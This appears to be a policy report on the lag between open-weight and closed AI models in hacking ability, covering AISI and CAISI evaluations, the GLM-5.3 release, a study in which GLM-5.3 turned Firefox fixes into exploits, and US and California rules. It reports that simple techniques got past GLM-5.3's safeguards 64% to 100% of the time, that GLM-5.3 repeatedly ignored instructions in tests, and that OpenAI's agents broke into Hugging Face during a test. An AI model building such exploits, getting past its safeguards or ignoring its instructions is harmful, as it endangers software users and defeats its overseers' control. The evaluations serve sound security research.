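When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The recent pace of progress can explain the remaining month. GPT-5.1 scored no higher in November 2025 than GPT-5 had in August, but by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had scored almost 10 points more. When closed models improve this fast, an 8-point gap represents less time than at the long-run rate.

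Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag if it is measured from when closed models were last not clearly better than open-weight ones, and six months if it is measured from when they first scored higher.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch's index was down to five points on 1 September 2026, or a little over four months at the long-run rate. Mozilla, which favours open models, also estimated the lag from METR's data on how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It found a lag of 4.4 months. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so their lead was:

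2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

In other words, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones could.

### The lag in hacking

The lag in the skills that matter most for misuse can differ from the lag on a general index. AISI has measured hacking ability separately since 2023. In July 2026, it published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

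AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest require only a technical background, while the hardest normally require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

It then put the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack required 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

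The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several tests using a statistical method that estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

A 120-point lead doubles the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one solves it about two-thirds of the time.

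Later measurements cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
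| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
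| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model that stops halfway through the attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at following a long plan.

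In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro's results since then nearly settle that question. AISI says the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, so the models people can download have become better at hacking as closed models have. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the new networks.

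An open-weight model that is close to closed models in general ability can still be far behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did far worse than the best closed models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for top US models. According to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

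CAISI found that GLM-5.2, by contrast, was four months behind closed models in hacking but six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A developer that relies on the lag to justify a release should therefore measure the lag separately for each dangerous skill.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length attempt at the network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Based on the developers' advertised prices, it estimated that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

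### Public and private tests

The questions in a public benchmark may end up in a model's training text. Even if they don't, a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on the kind of problem the benchmark contains. This is called overfitting, and it makes a model look better at unfamiliar work than it is.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open model to reach each level after a closed model first did. Some of the older scores came from the models' developers, and several of the "private" tests were only partly private.

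Open models may score lower on private tests because of poor hosting as well as overfitting. People who run these tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's API and use another hosting company instead. If that company has set the model up badly, the score understates the model's ability.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 avoided this problem. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It still found a much larger gap on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

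| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025, public mathematics problems | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, private programming test | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

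Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The comparison doesn't separate overfitting from other possible causes. All four models score above 90% on the science and mathematics questions, so those tests can show little difference between them.

Amazon published a wider comparison with Ergo, including scores on its private tests.

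| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE, public programming test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public command-line test | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, public science test | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) | 6.3 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private programming test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) | 55.3 |
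| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test of long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | 7.3 |

The open-weight K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the comparison on DeepSWE, so there was no lag on that test. On Ultra Long Horizon, the closed model Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as the best open model. Terminal-Bench Science, which is public, also shows a large gap, so the gap depends on the length and type of task as well as on whether the test is public.

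Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private tests but lost to it on most public ones. Moonshot may have tuned its model more closely to public benchmarks, or Amazon's private tests may resemble the work the company designed Ergo to do.

Ergo is 52 points behind Fable 5.2 on the long tasks, but it does better than GPT-5.5, which came out seven months before it. Closed models improved so quickly on this test that a large gap in scores can be a fairly short gap in time.

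### Unreleased models and uneven testing

All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available for testing. Its developer may have had it for months by then, and Epoch notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models. The technical lead is therefore probably longer than the published lag.

For defenders, the error is in the opposite direction. A hospital gains no time to prepare from a model that is kept inside a laboratory or available only to selected partners. Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access to Mythos by June 2026. Everyone else had to rely on those organisations' repairs, on closed models with tighter restrictions, or on open models that attackers could also use.

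Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard testers work to get a model's best performance. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this ability had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

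5.7 months × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) = 10 months

That is longer than the 5.7-month lag Lyptus found for open models. A tester could produce almost any lag by giving one model a much larger budget than another.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not optimise its set-up for them. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but left in place the refusals that every model had learned in training. None of these measurements shows how far an open model would trail if someone removed its refusals and trained it further for hacking.

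### Why open models stay close

Open-weight models trail by only a few months even though closed developers generally have much more computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, although it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index.

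One proposed cause is distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as The Decoder reported. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 processors, which are under US export controls. A public reply from Moonshot to either allegation is hard to find. Anthropic has reported one case of unauthorised distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models. That makes the first allegation more plausible but does not show how much K3 gained from distillation.

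By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect Fable 5's outputs and use them in post-training, but probably not to pre-train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot therefore probably built most of K3 without distilling Fable 5, although it could also have used outputs from earlier closed models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was good in general but weak at hacking, if Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. This is speculation, but it fits with the fact that Fable, as Anthropic sells it, declines hacking requests, so a developer training on its answers would find few attacks to learn from. But a few months later K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training.

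Access to better chips would let a developer train larger models and run more experiments. If Kratsios is right about the GB300s, outsiders may have underestimated how much computing power Moonshot had, and its progress would be less surprising.

In July 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put the lag at perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from the 6 to 9 months that people had been debating. But in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that the lag could grow again if closed developers train their models continuously on user feedback. A company that hosts its own model can collect this feedback from every customer, while a developer whose model runs on other people's computers sees much less of it. Lambert thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to keep paying for better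 models.

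## August to December 2026: the dispute over GLM-5.3 and attacks using open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's own measurements, the model found software flaws as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about the model. Tests and reports of real attacks that autumn gave their warnings some support, but nothing happened on the scale that the most alarmed commentators had predicted.

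### Eleven days of testing

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training on longer and more varied simulated tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model also got better at exploiting flaws, which is more dangerous than finding them. Z.ai said that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice that.

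Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's results for Reuters on the day of the announcement.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, finding flaws in code and confirming them | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, building working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| The same, in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 therefore matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. With four more hours, Mythos 5 completed 66 more tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25 more. The hours in the table probably differ from actual running time. According to benchmark footnotes cited in noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed on ExploitGym, which appears to be this test.

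Z.ai said it would hold back the weights while selected security partners tested the model and Z.ai strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days before its deadline. It had meanwhile published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, so the delay applied only to the larger model.

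During those 11 days, testers could look for weak points in the model's refusals while Z.ai could still retrain it. The partners could also check their own software before anyone else had the model. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. But 11 days is a short head start. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for about two months and were still finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

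The delay could not give Z.ai control over the model after its release. Z.ai had said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the training stays with a downloaded copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the published model.

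GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so it needs about 750 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. That rules out most home computers, but a criminal group can rent a suitable server as easily as a small company can.

### How GLM's safeguards performed

In July, the US government's CAISI reported mixed results from its tests of the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2. It found that the model would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. CAISI had tried only to trick the model with carefully worded requests. It noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists such tricks.

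Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that the model could build complete exploits without human help and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, but accepted that defenders could use it too.

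Even the lower figure offers little protection, since an attacker who makes three independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

The comparison with Claude is less informative about how well each company trained its model to refuse, because Anthropic surrounds Claude with classifiers and account checks that no downloaded model has. Simple techniques are also an easy test for a closed model to pass, and paid testers who put in more effort have found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. The result does show what an attacker would have gained in September by switching from Claude to GLM-5.3.

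The security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 capable but inconsistent. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could also cause problems for defenders who let it work on a live network.

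### The arguments and the interests behind them

On 17 August, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the level of the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Several people outside these two companies had already argued for openness. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a Paris technology conference in June 2025 that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open. He accused Anthropic's chief executive of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, which Anthropic denied. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argued for wide access to both kinds of model. Joshua Saxe was the technical lead for AI security at Meta before co-founding a security company,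 according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) was written for a general audience.

| Who | Strongest reason | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Anyone can now use abilities that they offer only with monitoring and, for the most dangerous tasks, vetting | They sell closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones |
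| Z.ai | Small security teams and volunteer programmers also need strong tools | It sells subscriptions and API access, and free weights bring in users |
| Huang | Outsiders can examine work done in the open | Nvidia sells processors to people who run models |
| Saxe | Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more processors | He co-founded a security company |
| Lambert and Xu | Sharing technology has made software more secure and helped the economy grow | Lambert has built open models |

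These interests do not make anyone's argument wrong. Nvidia's interest is less one-sided than it looks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud providers also buy its processors.

Brockman's warning came at an awkward time, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. This is probably the best real example of a defender needing an open model. Closed providers have since expanded their programmes for vetted security staff, which should make such refusals less common, but an organisation that discovers a break-in may not have already applied.

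Cost also matters to defenders. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai announced it and got results similar to Claude Opus 4.8's at a much lower price. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects.

Saxe adds that defenders can use AI to check software before they release it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. He points out that for several years attackers have had models that write persuasive messages, and have not transformed their operations with them. His argument is about who adopts AI fastest, and not every defender can move quickly. A hospital, for example, may depend on old equipment that its maker no longer repairs. Saxe also sees dangers in open models. In his interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed how governments could further train models such as GLM and Kimi to make extremely valuable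 cyber weapons.

He also thinks American companies should publish more weights, because abandoning the market for leading open models would be risky. If people are going to download a strong model anyway, an American developer could try to offer one with better safeguards than GLM-5.3. Those safeguards would reduce casual misuse but do less to stop skilled attackers, who could remove them or choose the Chinese model.

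Concentration of power, the main concern of Zuckerberg's August essay, was a practical problem for defenders that summer. Lambert and Xu mention a US government order in June that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign bank that relied on those models to check its software could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, but it could have kept using a model it had downloaded.

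Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, set aside whether restricting such abilities was wise. He interpreted a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these abilities from malicious people. If so, defenders should hurry whatever developers decide. A release can still do harm, however, because delaying it by even a few months gives defenders more time.

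### From a Firefox fix to a working attack

When Anthropic's report appeared, nobody outside the companies had publicly shown in detail what GLM-5.3 could do to software that millions of people use. Epoch AI did so a month later. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a repair and users receiving it. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a repair in the source code before Mozilla releases it to users. Mozilla describes security repairs as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them.

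The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Working alone, it identified which changes concerned security, worked out the flaws behind them and combined several into an attack. The attack used a web page that, as soon as it loaded, could read files on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

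This worked on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Firefox has about 200 million users. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

The Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the same approach failed against Google's Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000. It adds that every successful attack on Firefox also used an unpublished flaw, which let the model escape the restricted process in which the browser runs web pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Releasing fixes faster would therefore have blocked only part of each attack.

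Epoch's advice to software developers was to shorten the gap and avoid publishing repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

Skilled people knew how to exploit the patch gap long before GLM-5.3. The model made the work cheap and supplied most of the expertise, and because its weights are public, no provider could have noticed the 12 to 48 hours of suspicious activity and stopped it. This result is much better evidence of marginal risk than a benchmark score, because the target was real software and the researchers measured the cost. A comparison with what a moderately skilled person could have done in the same time with older tools would make the evidence stronger still.

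Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. This is a fair limitation of the result, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, and the step GLM-5.3 performed used to be among the hardest.

### Reports of real attacks

Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of major change. He expected attacks to increase faster, but without a sudden jump in danger.

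Many critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, were then disclosed in what people in the industry called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still saw a difference between technology companies working extremely hard to repair their products and public infrastructure failing.

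A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence of misuse, because defenders used AI to look for flaws throughout 2026 and each one they found and repaired added to the count. Reports of attacks are better evidence.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop, the agency said attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. It also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Lambert's expectation of faster growth without a sudden jump.

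On 5 December, Newsweek reported a broader FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "AI-enabled" can describe attacks using closed or open-weight models, so the warning supports the claim that AI-assisted attacks are increasing more than it supports any claim about open weights.

The timing does not establish whether GLM-5.3 caused the rise that the British agency saw. The model is an obvious possible cause because Z.ai published its weights a week before September began, but Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Attackers' own tools were also improving. In the week of GLM-5.3's announcement, before its weights were public, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's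 government, according to Axios. Open-source agent software can direct a closed model just as well as an open one.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Concern about foreign governments using open-weight models is older than GLM-5.3, and it first centered on American models. In November 2024, James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They did this to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions to support decisions. A separate paper by researchers at a state-owned aircraft company described using Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

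Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, doubted that such a small dataset could have added much. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT did better than some other models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army had used ChatBIT.

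The case is good evidence that a licence does not stop a foreign military from using a model, but it does little to show that Llama gave the Chinese army an important advantage. Within days of the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama too. By 2026, Chinese developers were publishing stronger models than the old Llama, so withholding American weights would have kept less from the Chinese army than it might have in 2023.

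### Why public records undercount open models

Reuters learned about ChatBIT because its developers had described it in a paper, but most people who misuse a downloaded model do not publish papers about it. The provider of a closed model can search its own logs. That is how Anthropic counted 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking in a year and discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. Z.ai has no such logs for copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's servers.

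The number of known cases depends on how many there are and how likely someone is to detect and report each one:

known cases = actual cases × share detected and reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with open ones. If investigators identify the model in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public record will contain 200 attacks with closed models and 10 with open ones. A reader might conclude that criminals use closed models 20 times as often, when they use both equally. Nobody knows the real identification rates, so simple arithmetic can't correct the record.

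Attackers' choices further distort the evidence of misuse. Saxe expects them to avoid relying heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for misuse and block it. If he is right, the attackers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs are mostly those who were careless, thought they could disguise their work or needed the strongest model available. Well-resourced attackers sometimes accept the risk of detection, as the espionage group that used Claude did. Fewer will need to as open models improve, so a fall in detected misuse at a closed provider could mean either that its safeguards are working or that attackers have switched to open models.

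This weakens arguments on both sides. Lambert noted how little public evidence of harm there was a month after GLM-5.3's release, but that may be partly because nobody could see which model attackers used. Critics still can't assume there was a lot of hidden harm, because victims notice many attacks whatever model the attacker used, and a wave of hospitals or power companies going offline would be hard to miss.

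Records from victims avoid some of the bias because they do not depend on a provider's logs, but malicious code rarely shows which model wrote it. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's server with the model or an API key still on it. These cases are the best available way to compare the two routes, but the sample is skewed towards attackers who left their servers where someone could find them.

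## 2023 to 2026: what governments require of closed and open-weight developers

Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, so a law that applies only after misuse will rarely be enforced against an open-weight developer. Governments have instead mostly written rules that apply before release. These rules vary widely in how much effect they have after people have downloaded the weights, but most have very little.

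### Biden's reporting duties

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023) created the first federal duties for developers of large models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights against theft and their red-teaming results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences.

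These duties were the same for open and closed models. A company that planned to publish weights would have had to show the government its test results first, but the order gave officials no power to stop the release. The threshold was also too high to apply to open models at the time. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a little over a third of the amount that triggered a report.

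The order also commissioned the NTIA report and required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

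Meta could not have shut down a copy of Llama on a stranger's computer the way a company can shut down a model hosted on its own servers. Early drafts of the bill did not clearly exclude such copies from the shutdown duty, and open-weight developers objected that no one could comply. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to turn it off. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers could then have complied, but the duty would have had no effect on downloaded weights.

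Opponents, including Meta and OpenAI, were not satisfied. The duty of care still covered many modified versions, so the state could have sued a developer after somebody else fine-tuned its model and caused a disaster. Responsibility passed to the person who modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This liability was the only part of the bill that would still have applied after someone downloaded the weights. The bill could not have retrieved them, but a developer that expected to be sued would have had a strong reason to test a maliciously retrained copy first, or not to publish the weights at all. The main dispute was over which of these the bill would have caused more often.

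Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue over $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model of that size, a summary of their risk assessments. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has similar requirements, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

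SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, which is harder for a company whose model runs on other people's machines than for one with logs. Members of the public can also report incidents, which partly makes up for that difficulty. The law may not last, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expect the order to face legal hurdles.

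### A closed model switched off in one evening

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open weights as a way to make American models the world's standard. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly and set no conditions for doing so. It also recommended cheaper access to computing for start-ups and universities.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability made the US government more cautious, at least about closed models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing system.

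Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another route. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that officials had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. According to HEAL Security, the department relied partly on a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

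The letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company decided it could comply immediately only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

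On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

The episode is the clearest example so far of a government stopping the use of a model already on sale. The letter worked within hours because Anthropic held the only usable copies. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have closed its API without stopping the downloaded copies. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded before it took effect, would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights but expressly exempted published weights.

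### The review of GPT-5.6

The US government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its general release. For several weeks, only a small group of government-vetted partners could use the model. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the Commerce Department's CAISI ran the review, with involvement from the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, and Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

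OpenAI had a good reason to wait voluntarily, even though no law required it to, because a competitor had just lost all access to its best models for more than two weeks.

The White House showed companies the full review framework in August but did not publish it. The framework covers only closed models and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Excluding open models is odd if the concern is misuse, since a mistake with a hosted model is much easier to correct. A practical argument for excluding them is that Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and would not volunteer for an American review, so including open models would mostly have slowed American ones.

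Some open developers were also unhappy with the exclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that some smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would entrench closed models, because only a handful of companies took part in the discussions. Sources told The Daily Signal (2026) that open models could still come under the framework later.

### Bans, tests and a speed limit

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, US officials considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models. The administration set them aside for the time being after companies objected, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario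 Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei nevertheless opposed a ban. He pointed out that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. A ban could keep a model off American clouds and out of procurement contracts, but anyone with a copy could go on using it.

Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He took no position on whether publishing weights makes a model riskier, and thought this should be determined by testing each model. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, since Chinese developers publish weights that Americans can download. Without China's agreement, an American testing law could hold back Meta's next model without affecting Moonshot's.

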